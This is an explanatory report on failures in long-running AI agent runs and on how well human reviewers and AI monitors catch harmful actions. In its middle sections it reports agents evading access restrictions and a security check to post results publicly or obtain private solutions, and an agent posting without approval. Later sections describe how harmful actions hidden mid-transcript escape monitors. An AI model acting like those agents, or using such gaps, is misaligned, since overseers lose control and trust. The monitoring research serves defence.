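An agent may also fail because it loses track of facts that keep changing. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this in 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. Each turn reported events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asked one question about the result. A program kept the exact state and calculated the right answer to every question.

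In one condition, the model saw the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it saw only the new turn and a summary of the current state, which the program had calculated. If turn 7 reported that a warehouse had received 40 crates and turn 8 asked how many it now held, the model in the first condition had to work out the total from the whole conversation, while in the second it could read the stock from the summary.

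A fall in accuracy could simply mean that later questions were harder, so Şenol built a scale of 12 difficulty levels and adjusted the questions to each model's ability before the main test. The difficulty stayed constant in some conversations and changed at fixed points in others. Each of the three models had 30 conversations in each condition.

| Model | Turns 1–5, full history | Turns 6–20, full history | Turns 21–100, full history | Turns 21–100, verified summary |
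|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

With the full history, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns in all three models, even in conversations where every question was easy. In those easy conversations, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the summary. Over all 100 turns and all levels of difficulty, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the summary. The summary also reduced the prompt at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.

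The summary shortened the context, removed the model's earlier answers and supplied a correct state at the same time, so Şenol presents the result as a test of a remedy and doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. Supplying the correct state may well account for most of the gain, because the program did all the bookkeeping and left the model with a single question to answer.

A separate experiment better isolates the effect of a model's own earlier answers. Şenol split 48 maths word problems into four to nine pieces each and gave models one piece per turn, either with or without their previous replies. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, but that difference could be due to chance. Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information even after it had received every piece, which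 had been the right response on earlier turns.

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered from the conversation alone. A coding agent can check the state of its work by listing the files or running the tests. It is more likely to lose track when the state it needs isn't recorded anywhere it can check, or when it doesn't check.

Much of running a small business is keeping track of stock and money. METR noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR doesn't say what the errors were, but neither job has a test suite the agent can run to check its understanding of the situation.

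### Failing without warning signs

Someone running a real agent has no correct answers to check its replies against, so Şenol examined whether other qualities of a model's replies would reveal the problem before accuracy fell. Şenol measured consistency (whether the model gave the same answer when asked several times from the same context), coherence (whether it avoided contradictions between neighbouring reasoning steps) and stability (how similar its repeated replies were).

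Stability, coherence and consistency scores gave no dependable warning of failure. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Consistency dropped further, from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already fallen. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. A model with a wrong stock figure can calculate from it sensibly and get the same wrong answer every time.

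Şenol also applied five statistical methods for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. To count as an early warning, a signal had to trigger an alarm before a fall in accuracy triggered one, produce few false alarms and work across models. No signal met all three criteria. With the full history, the decline began at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline.

The conversations with verified summaries had a steadier baseline, and the only change to detect was a shift to harder questions. With Llama-3 70B, one rule based on coherence flagged 11 of the 18 conversations in which the questions became harder, but also 6 of the 12 in which nothing changed. With Gemma 3 12B, it flagged 16 of the 18 with a change and 3 of the 12 without one.

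A fall in accuracy is hard to detect partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a monitor knows whether each of the last 20 answers was right, and normal accuracy is 80%. If the chance of a false alarm at a single check is set at 5%, the monitor will catch a fall 80% of the time only if accuracy drops by at least 24 percentage points. Pooling answers from six conversations reduces this to 10 points, because random variation in measured accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Checking repeatedly during a run adds more chances of a false alarm.

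The negative result covers only the signals Şenol tried. He didn't test measures of the model's uncertainty about its next words, or compare the agent's answer with one from a fresh copy that hasn't seen the history. That comparison seems promising for long runs because a fresh copy wouldn't share the agent's accumulated mistakes.

### Forgotten instructions and lossy summaries

An agent can do each step competently and still forget a condition it received at the start. During internal use of a model built for very long runs, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Training for this helped the model stay within its instructions for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for the problem or the improvement, so it is hard to know how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem.

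In the migration, the instruction to leave the customer database alone takes up about ten tokens. By the time the context holds 200,000 tokens, it is one twenty-thousandth of what the model is reading. A model that handles long contexts well can still find the instruction, but compaction may remove it from the context.

Training can help a model pay attention to an instruction that is still in its context. But if compaction has removed the instruction, the program around the model has to put it back, for example by attaching the original request to every new summary.

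Facts about the work can disappear in the same way, as the three skipped tests did in the invented excerpt from the migration.

Small losses add up over repeated compactions. Suppose a constraint has a 95% chance of surviving each one. After ten compactions, as in the migration, it would have about a 60% chance of still being there. The real figure would depend on the constraint. A prominent rule that survives the first summary will probably survive the rest, while a remark that the engineer made in passing may be lost in the first one.

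There is little direct evidence on how much compaction hurts an agent's performance. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simple program that compacted the context automatically, and it appeared to do worse than with METR's usual setup. But METR had spent much less time refining that program and couldn't run it on exactly the same tasks, so information lost in compaction is only one possible reason for the difference.

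Compaction can also help. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier history reduced self-conditioning, and Şenol's models did far better with a short summary than with the full conversation. That summary was guaranteed to be correct, though, and Şenol expects models to do less well with summaries they write themselves. If an agent summarises a mistake as a fact, the mistake stays in its context after the evidence that could have exposed it has been removed.

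### Competing instructions and goals

Sometimes an agent still has its original instruction but follows a conflicting one that it reads during the run. OpenAI describes a case from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agent followed the contest's instructions and got around the restrictions on its outside access to do so.

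The agent took an hour to find a way out. Earlier models had stopped when they hit the same restrictions. OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

In another run, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to obtain these private submissions, deliberately evading a security check in the process. Its aim had changed from solving the problem to obtaining a solution. A scoring program that checks only the final answer can't detect this change.

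It isn't clear that either case was gradual drift. The agent in the contest might have chosen GitHub over Slack even if the conflict had arisen in its first minute, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the other agent forgot the user's instruction or overrode it. The long runs clearly did give the agents time to read more material with instructions in it and to keep trying after the first attempt failed.

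The overnight migration could easily produce a similar conflict. If the code contained a note for developers to test every change against real customer records, an agent intent on finishing the job properly might treat it as permission to use the database. The engineer's safest option would be to withhold the database password, because an agent that overrode her instruction still couldn't connect.

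### What newer models do better

Models have become much better at carrying out many steps correctly. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

State tracking has probably improved as well. Şenol left Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, out of the main test because it did so well on even the hardest questions that the difficulty scale didn't work. His check of the model used single questions, though, so it doesn't show how well the model would do after 100 turns.

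In Hamilton's analysis, newer models have a much lower overall hazard (λ) than older ones, and with METR's newer data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus were about level with humans. But k has hardly changed between model generations. It remains well above the human value of about 0.37, so people's success rates drop off more slowly as tasks get longer. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on tasks far beyond it and worse on very short ones.

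The human figure may be misleading, because it combines people of different abilities. The weaker people fail early and the stronger ones remain, so the hazard appears to fall even if nobody gets better during a task. Combining tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. Hamilton also warns that his estimates of k rest on limited data, especially for the older models, which failed most tasks almost immediately.

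Persistence can also cause problems. The model in OpenAI's contest case was better than its predecessors at continuing after a setback, the same ability that makes long runs useful. OpenAI reports seeing no serious circumvention of safeguards for several weeks after it retrained the model and added monitoring. Because it made both changes together, we can't tell from its account how much of the improvement came from the retraining.

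## Why do people miss problems in long runs?

In the invented migration excerpt, the command that replaced the test settings was one of about 1,000. An engineer who stayed up to watch would have seen hundreds of ordinary edits before it, and its empty output would have looked normal. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, and their results suggest that human monitoring is a weaker safeguard than one might expect.

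### Watching for rare events

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter about tank crews, traces vigilance research back to British airmen who used radar to search for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The airmen were well trained and had good reason to care, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

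In Mackworth's Clock Test, participants watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. In two-hour sessions, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, with at least half of the loss coming in the first 15 minutes. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all helped.

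The chapter summarises what affects performance, P, in an equation:

P = f(M, S, U, B, C)

M is the sense the person uses, S is how noticeable the signal is, U is uncertainty about when and where it will appear, B is the background of harmless events, and C is the complexity of the task. Nobody has worked out the full form of f, so the equation serves only as a checklist of factors. U and B matter most for agents. People miss more signals when signals are rare. They also miss more when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A faster agent is therefore probably harder to watch, even if it makes no more mistakes per tool call.

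People can miss a signal because they can't tell it from an ordinary event or because they have become less willing to report signals. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as sensitivity (d′) and the response criterion (β). In many experiments, sensitivity held steady during a session while participants became less willing to report signals (β rose), perhaps because they learned how rare the signals were.

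A high β can even be rational. If a share p of commands is dangerous, and correct decisions bring no extra reward, the criterion that minimises a reviewer's total cost is

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A reviewer with a d′ of 3 would judge 93% of commands correctly if half of them were dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous and both kinds of error are equally bad, her best β is 999. Under the theory's usual bell-curve assumptions, she would then catch only 21% of the dangerous commands. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, her best β is about 10 and she would catch 77%. A reviewer who treats a wrong approval as no worse than a needless interruption could therefore miss most dangerous commands even when she isn't tired.

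### How closely does this resemble supervising an agent?

Mackworth's participants knew what to look for, but they had only a moment to see it. An engineer can scroll back through an agent's output, which makes her job easier, but she may not recognise a problem such as the copied settings file when she sees it.

The chapter reports that sensitivity itself falls mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly or the person has to hold a lot in memory. Watching a fast agent live can involve all of these. In one experiment, Fisk and Schneider found a decline only on tasks that still took deliberate effort, not on those that participants had practised until they became automatic. Practice may not help much with monitoring agents, because deciding whether a command fits an instruction from six hours ago is unlikely to become automatic.

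People can also miss problems that build up slowly. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that an agent can gradually gain access to more tools and systems until it does far more than anyone approved, although "nothing dramatic happens in any single moment".

Because of these differences, we can't assume Mackworth's 10% applies to agents. Most people don't watch an agent for half an hour, since the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The laboratory results are most relevant to someone who spends an afternoon answering approval requests, or whose job is to watch other people's agents.

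### Relying on automation that is usually right

When a machine takes over the routine actions, a person's job changes from doing the work to watching for the machine's occasional failures. People are poorly suited to that task, according to the National Research Council chapter. An engineer who converts 400 files herself learns the code as she goes. If an agent converts them, she examines the work only when something may have gone wrong, and she then has to judge code she knows less well.

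Someone monitoring a long run will probably also be doing something else. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with automated systems, finds that complacency, or checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. People who use long-running agents are almost certain to be in this situation, because they use the agents to free up time for other work. Checking also comes to seem pointless when an agent is right 99 times out of 100.

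The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it properly. An incident at Meta in March 2026 looks like an example. The Information reported that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the colleague followed the advice, and as a result some engineers gained access to systems they had no permission to see.

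Sensitive company and user data stayed exposed for about two hours (almost two according to Futurism, and over two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It confirmed the incident to The Information and said that "no user data was mishandled". According to Engadget, Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified causes.

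Srikumar and Nguyen write that the agent itself exposed the data. But Meta's spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), that the agent only answered a question and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the incident by making other checks. The spokesperson also said that the post carried a disclaimer identifying its author as a bot, and that the employee knew this. Meta has an interest in blaming a person rather than its own agent, but The Information's account doesn't contradict Meta on who made the change. We can therefore learn little about long runs from the incident, but it does show that having a person apply an agent's advice to a live system offers no protection if that person doesn't check the advice.

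### How carefully do users approve actions?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. It reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some things. But a plan gives a user more to disagree with. Someone might reject a plan because she prefers another design, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

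Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment, the closest thing so far to a controlled study of people supervising an agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

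The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Overall, 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command they were shown. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had rejected.

The drop from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue and is much steeper than the decline in Mackworth's sessions. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor assigned the timing of the dangerous command at random. If the timing wasn't random, testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the effect of time. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

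Testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they had no code or customers of their own to protect, but knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or had become reluctant to reject anything. Anthropic published the results to support making the automated check the default, which it has been since August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

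Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. These data are harder to interpret because users often chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

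Despite the 13.6% result, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who knows that a particular command matters can give it closer attention than they would give the fiftieth request of the afternoon.

### Complacency or a better strategy?

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often. This could be complacency or, as Anthropic interprets it, a sensible change of strategy.

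The Decoder read the same data more sceptically and wrote that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. In relative terms, though, interruptions and automatic approval both roughly doubled. The disagreement is about whether four more interruptions per 100 turns can replace the approvals users gave up. Approval requests show a person every risky command, whereas interruptions depend on the person noticing something unprompted.

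People's reasons for interrupting give a better idea of what they notice. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also commonly interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. Dangerous actions are rare, so they would make up a small share of interruptions even if users caught every one.

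Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that staff had not simply stopped paying attention, but it only measures whether tasks were completed, and an agent can complete a task after opening files it should not have opened.

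Both readings seem partly right. Users reject plans and correct misunderstandings, so they are paying attention to where the work is heading, and moving their effort there makes sense. There is much less evidence that they notice a single dangerous command, and an interruption may come too late to stop one. A company that lets its engineers stop approving individual steps should have another way to block irreversible actions.

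### How often do people still step in?

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* states, so the figure doesn't show how often people intervene per hour of running time. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described the hours as the time the agents took.

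Some of the success belongs to OpenAI's researchers, who intervened during the runs. If the researchers had started the same tasks and gone home, fewer would probably have succeeded, though it's unclear how many fewer because OpenAI doesn't say what the interventions were. Some may have rescued a failing run, while others may have answered a question or added a request. A program also judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

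The figure gives the engineer with the overnight migration a reason to do more before she leaves. She could answer the agent's likely questions, tell it what to do if it gets stuck, and have it work on a copy of the code. She could also have it finish one folder before she leaves, so that she can correct any misunderstanding before it affects the others.

### One person, many agents

Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have 19 minutes for each hour of agent work, and one who spent a quarter of her day supervising would have about five. The migration agent, for example, produces roughly 115,000 words an hour, and she could read about 1% of them in five minutes.

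Agent use varies widely from person to person. OpenAI's median researcher by agent usage was spending over $600 a day on agents at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was spending over $7,000. Fortune reported that a few users seem comfortable with many agents, while most use them sparingly. Spending depends on the model as well as the number of agents, but the heaviest users probably have the least time to give each agent.

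Laboratory studies of people watching several displays give conflicting results. In one study described in the National Research Council chapter, Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed signals throughout. Later studies found that more mental work can help people stay alert, but only up to a fairly low workload. So it isn't clear whether someone monitoring ten agents would get worse over a day or simply miss a lot from the start.

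Monitoring agents also takes more work than watching a display, where the observer can respond to a flashing light at once. An engineer who gets a request from one of ten agents for permission to change a configuration file has to remember what that agent was doing and why, while the other nine keep working.

### Too many alerts

Companies can reduce how much people have to watch by using a monitor, a program that reads an agent's activity and flags possible problems for a person. Security teams already work this way, but Srikumar and Nguyen write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They add that 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout, though that figure doesn't show how much of the burnout comes from alerts.

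False alarms outnumber real ones because real problems are so rare. Suppose 100 agents make 1,000 tool calls each in a day, and 10 of those 100,000 calls are dangerous. An earlier version of Anthropic's automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of internal traffic and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. A monitor with those error rates would flag about 400 harmless calls and 8 dangerous ones, so only about 2% of its alerts would be real. Reviewing every alert for three minutes would take about 20 hours, which is a full-time job for two or three people. In Anthropic's product, a person sees few of the blocked calls because most go back to the agent, which tries another approach.

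Those reviewers would be in much the same position as Mackworth's participants, looking for one real case in about 50. They might also need specialist knowledge. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, the reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory. According to The Indian Express, METR counts a human reviewer wrongly clearing a flagged action as one way a monitoring system can fail.

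Raising the threshold for an alert would spare the reviewers some work but let more real problems through. In several laboratory studies, people who trained with frequent signals later caught more of them, even when signals had become rare. A company could instead mix known examples of dangerous actions into its reviewers' queue, and it would also learn how many of them the reviewers miss.

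## Can an AI monitor read a whole run reliably?

An engineer who doesn't have time to read a two-million-token transcript could have another language model read it. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check caught most of the dangerous commands that paid testers had approved, but it only had to judge a single command. A monitor that reads a whole run has to find the dangerous command among everything else the agent did, and models tend to get worse at this as the transcript grows.

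Long inputs reduce accuracy even on easy tasks. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave models deliberately simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words, and found that they did worse as the input grew, often unevenly. Earlier research that *CORVUS* reviews found that models often underuse the middle of a long prompt, and that extra length can lower performance even when the model retrieves all the information it needs. Monitoring is probably harder than these tasks, because the monitor doesn't know in advance what the problem looks like or whether there is one.

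### The context-rot experiments

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested how well models find harmful actions in very long agent transcripts. They point out that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. They made longer test cases in two ways.

In one test, researchers added a harmful action to one of the agent's shell commands in a harmless Claude Code transcript. The action either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a program. The monitors could recognise these actions when the transcript ended right after them, so misses in a longer transcript are probably due to the surrounding text.

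The other test used a transcript of an agent maliciously disabling a firewall, taken from an existing set of test cases called MonitorBench. Martin and Roger added harmless Claude Code transcripts either before this transcript or on both sides of it. The harm is subtler than in the inserted commands.

The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at several levels of reasoning effort. Their prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to check transcripts after a run. It described the kinds of harm to look for, and the monitors had to give a true or false verdict on the whole transcript.

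A monitor can catch more harm by flagging more transcripts, so Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. They didn't measure the false positive rate precisely below that limit, so one model may have flagged transcripts more readily than another. They therefore consider comparisons of the same model at different transcript lengths more reliable than comparisons between models.

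The monitors missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often when the firewall transcripts followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. These multiples don't show which monitor was best, because a monitor whose miss rate rose thirtyfold must have started at about 3% or less, while one whose rate doubled could have started as high as 50%. But every monitor missed some attacks in the longer transcripts, and none caught all the obvious ones in the other test's long transcripts.

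How much this matters depends on how far recall falls. Suppose one overnight run in 100 contains a serious harmful action, and the monitor flags 2% of harmless runs. If the monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs, a clean verdict reduces the chance that a run is harmful from 1% to 0.05%. If it catches only 5%, the chance falls only to 0.97%, so the engineer learns almost nothing from a clean verdict.

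### Harm in the middle of a transcript

When Martin and Roger put 500,000 tokens of harmless activity before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, the share of attacks caught by the model without extended reasoning fell to 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

The same pattern appeared when the obvious harmful command was moved to different places in a transcript. Monitors missed it most often in the middle, and the effect was stronger without extended reasoning.

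When a monitor reads a finished run, most of the agent's actions are somewhere in the middle of the text. In the invented migration, the agent replaced the test settings at call 612 of about 1,000. At 2,000 tokens per call, about 1.2 million tokens come before that command and nearly 800,000 after it. A monitor reading at the moment of the call would still have the earlier text to read, but not the later text. Martin and Roger also warn that a misaligned agent might be harder to catch if it waited until late in a session to do harm.

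### Reasoning, reminders and training

More reasoning usually improved recall, but Claude Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning budget when it had one, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from extra reasoning when the harmless text came before the firewall transcript. The benefit may come partly from the prompt's format, which required the monitor to give its verdict on the first line. A model without a separate reasoning stage therefore had to decide before it wrote any analysis.

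Martin and Roger also followed every tool call in the transcript with a reminder to look for harmful actions. They had noticed that monitors recognised the obvious commands when the transcript ended right after them, and a reminder prompts the monitor in a similar way after each call. Reminders improved recall for these commands but not for the firewall attacks with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

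Reminders are still worth trying because they add little to what the monitor reads. If each one takes 50 tokens, 1,000 of them would add 50,000 tokens to the migration's two million, or 2.5%. Reminders may fail on subtler attacks because the monitor has to compare the action with what the user asked for, which could be hundreds of thousands of tokens away.

Training a monitor for long transcripts was less successful. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens, using two kinds of training data. Training on the first kind, real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks, helped a lot with similar attacks in the test but made no statistically significant difference to recall on the padded firewall transcripts. Martin and Roger suspect that the model had mainly learned to notice shell commands that looked out of place.

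The second kind was generated records, such as a company's spending approvals, with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. Training on these helped slightly with the inserted commands but made the model worse on the firewall test. Making the records more varied didn't help. GPT-4.1 was already an old model, and 65,000 tokens is much shorter than the transcripts that caused the worst failures, so other training might still work.

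*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. These probes are small models that read the internal states of the model they monitor rather than its text. Training them on long inputs cost more than ten times as much to reach similar results.

### Length or dilution?

Padding a transcript makes it longer and makes the harmful part a smaller share of the text. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated the two effects with 15 safety classifiers, which are small models that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe (two settings of one model count as two classifiers).

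In one test, Chen and colleagues surrounded a harmful passage with neutral Wikipedia text. In the other, they repeated the harmful passage to reach the same length without diluting the harm. Average recall fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words with the Wikipedia text, and from 85% to 68% with the repeated passage. Length alone therefore accounts for about a third of the drop in the Wikipedia test, and dilution for most of the rest.

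Shortening the input helps only if the harmful passage stays in it. When Chen and colleagues gave six of the classifiers only the harmful passage, recall rose from 48% to 70%. Recall fell to 24% when they gave the classifiers the same amount of random surrounding text instead.

These classifiers are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and their developers trained and tested them almost entirely on short text, so their recall at 32,768 words can't be used to predict a larger model's. But if dilution also explains most of the larger models' misses, splitting a transcript into pieces should help, because each harmful action then makes up a larger share of what the monitor reads.

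### The cost of reading a run repeatedly

Another option is to read the run several times as it grows. In the fullest version that Martin and Roger describe, the monitor reads the whole run so far at every action. A version that uses less compute does this at only some actions. More frequent reading improved detection because the monitor could see a harmful action while it was still recent. Reading during the run also gives the operator a chance to stop it.

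The cost rises quickly, since each pass includes the text of all the earlier ones. If a monitor makes m evenly spaced passes over a run of N tokens, pass number k reads kN/m tokens, and the total is

N/m × (1 + 2 + … + m) = N(m + 1)/2

If a monitor rereads a run from the start at ten evenly spaced points, it reads 5.5 million tokens to check a run of 1 million. If a monitor could fit the whole two-million-token migration in its context and reread the run so far after each of the 1,000 calls, it would read about a billion tokens. Caching can reduce the computation this requires, as it does for the agent.

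As an illustration, the table compares ways of reading a run of 1 million tokens.

| Reading schedule | Total tokens read | Longest single input | Tokens between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass at the end | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 passes over everything so far | 5.5 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 100 passes over everything so far | 50.5 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10 separate windows of 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
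| 19 windows of 100,000, each overlapping the last by half | 1.9 million | 100,000 | 50,000 |

Repeated passes reduce the amount of text after a harmful action, but not the amount before it. Martin and Roger's monitors did worse with 800,000 tokens before the firewall transcript, even when nothing came after it. A monitor on its hundredth pass has the same difficulty with an action late in the run, even one that has just happened.

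More readings also produce more false alarms. If each of ten readings had an independent 2% chance of flagging a harmless run, 18% of harmless runs would get at least one flag. The real figure is probably lower for repeated passes, because they share most of their text and are likely to make the same mistakes. Errors are more likely to be independent when the readings cover separate windows. To keep the rate for the whole run at 2%, the operator would have to cut the rate per window to about 0.2%, which would also make the monitor miss more real problems.

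### Reading in separate windows

Reading a run in separate windows takes no more compute than a single pass and keeps every input short. It is also the obvious choice for runs too long for the monitor's context window. Chen and colleagues tested a version that adjusts its settings to the length of the input, and it improved the average performance of six classifiers by 22%.

However, the monitor can't connect events in different windows. If two events are 50,000 tokens apart and the windows are 100,000 tokens long with no overlap, the events have only a 50% chance of landing in the same window. Overlapping the windows by half guarantees that any two events up to 50,000 tokens apart appear together in at least one window, but the monitor then has to read nearly twice as many tokens.

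Overlapping windows would not have been enough in the migration, because a window of 100,000 tokens covers only 50 calls and the agent may have opened the staging settings 400 calls before it copied them. A monitor reading the window with the copy would see one settings file routinely copied over another, followed by passing tests.

Some distant links are easy to restore. The operator can put the engineer's original request at the top of every window, so the instruction to stay out of the customer database is always in view. The contents of the settings file are harder to restore, because nobody knows in advance that they will matter. A monitor that could search the earlier transcript might look them up, but only if something suspicious about the copy prompted a search.

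### Extracting the facts before judging them

Another way to connect distant events is to have one model collect the relevant facts and another judge them. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this on a bank-transfer task from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent may have a hidden harmful assignment. The agent's official job is to read a user's emails, work out how much she owes her friends and pay them. Yang and colleagues added unrelated emails and file searches so that the longest transcripts exceeded 50,000 tokens, then had seven Claude models rate how suspicious each transcript was on a scale from 1 to 5.

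They measured each monitor by its suspicion gap, Δ, the average score for harmful transcripts minus the average for matching harmless ones:

Δ = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

A monitor that can't tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones has a gap of zero between their scores, whether it rates everything 1 or everything 5. A test that measures only recall could therefore make an overly suspicious monitor look good. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes gave harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones. By contrast, most of Chen and colleagues' classifiers missed more harmful text as inputs grew but were no more likely to flag harmless text.

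In Yang and colleagues' alternative, the first model reads the whole transcript and lists relevant facts, such as payments and instructions, without judging them. The second model gives the score using only this list. For most kinds of violation, this method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap to more than 1.5 in the longest transcripts.

The first model needed different instructions for each of the four kinds of violation, so this method works best when the operator already knows what to look for. The method was also weaker in some cases where the agent split a prohibited payment into smaller ones, because the list described the payments so neutrally that the second model didn't always identify them as suspicious. It helped Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model tested, only a little on the more complicated violations. Each combination of length and position had only 20 transcripts, so small differences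 between conditions could be due to chance.

### Differences between monitors

Input length affects some monitors much more than others. In *LongGuard*, as inputs grew longer over the same range, recall fell from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and from 86% to less than 1% for WildGuard-7B.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found a similar split in September among seven general-purpose models acting as monitors. They had to detect whether an AI service had leaked one customer's data to another. Each monitor received two runs of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed, and was told to block the response if the assistant stated a different value in each run.

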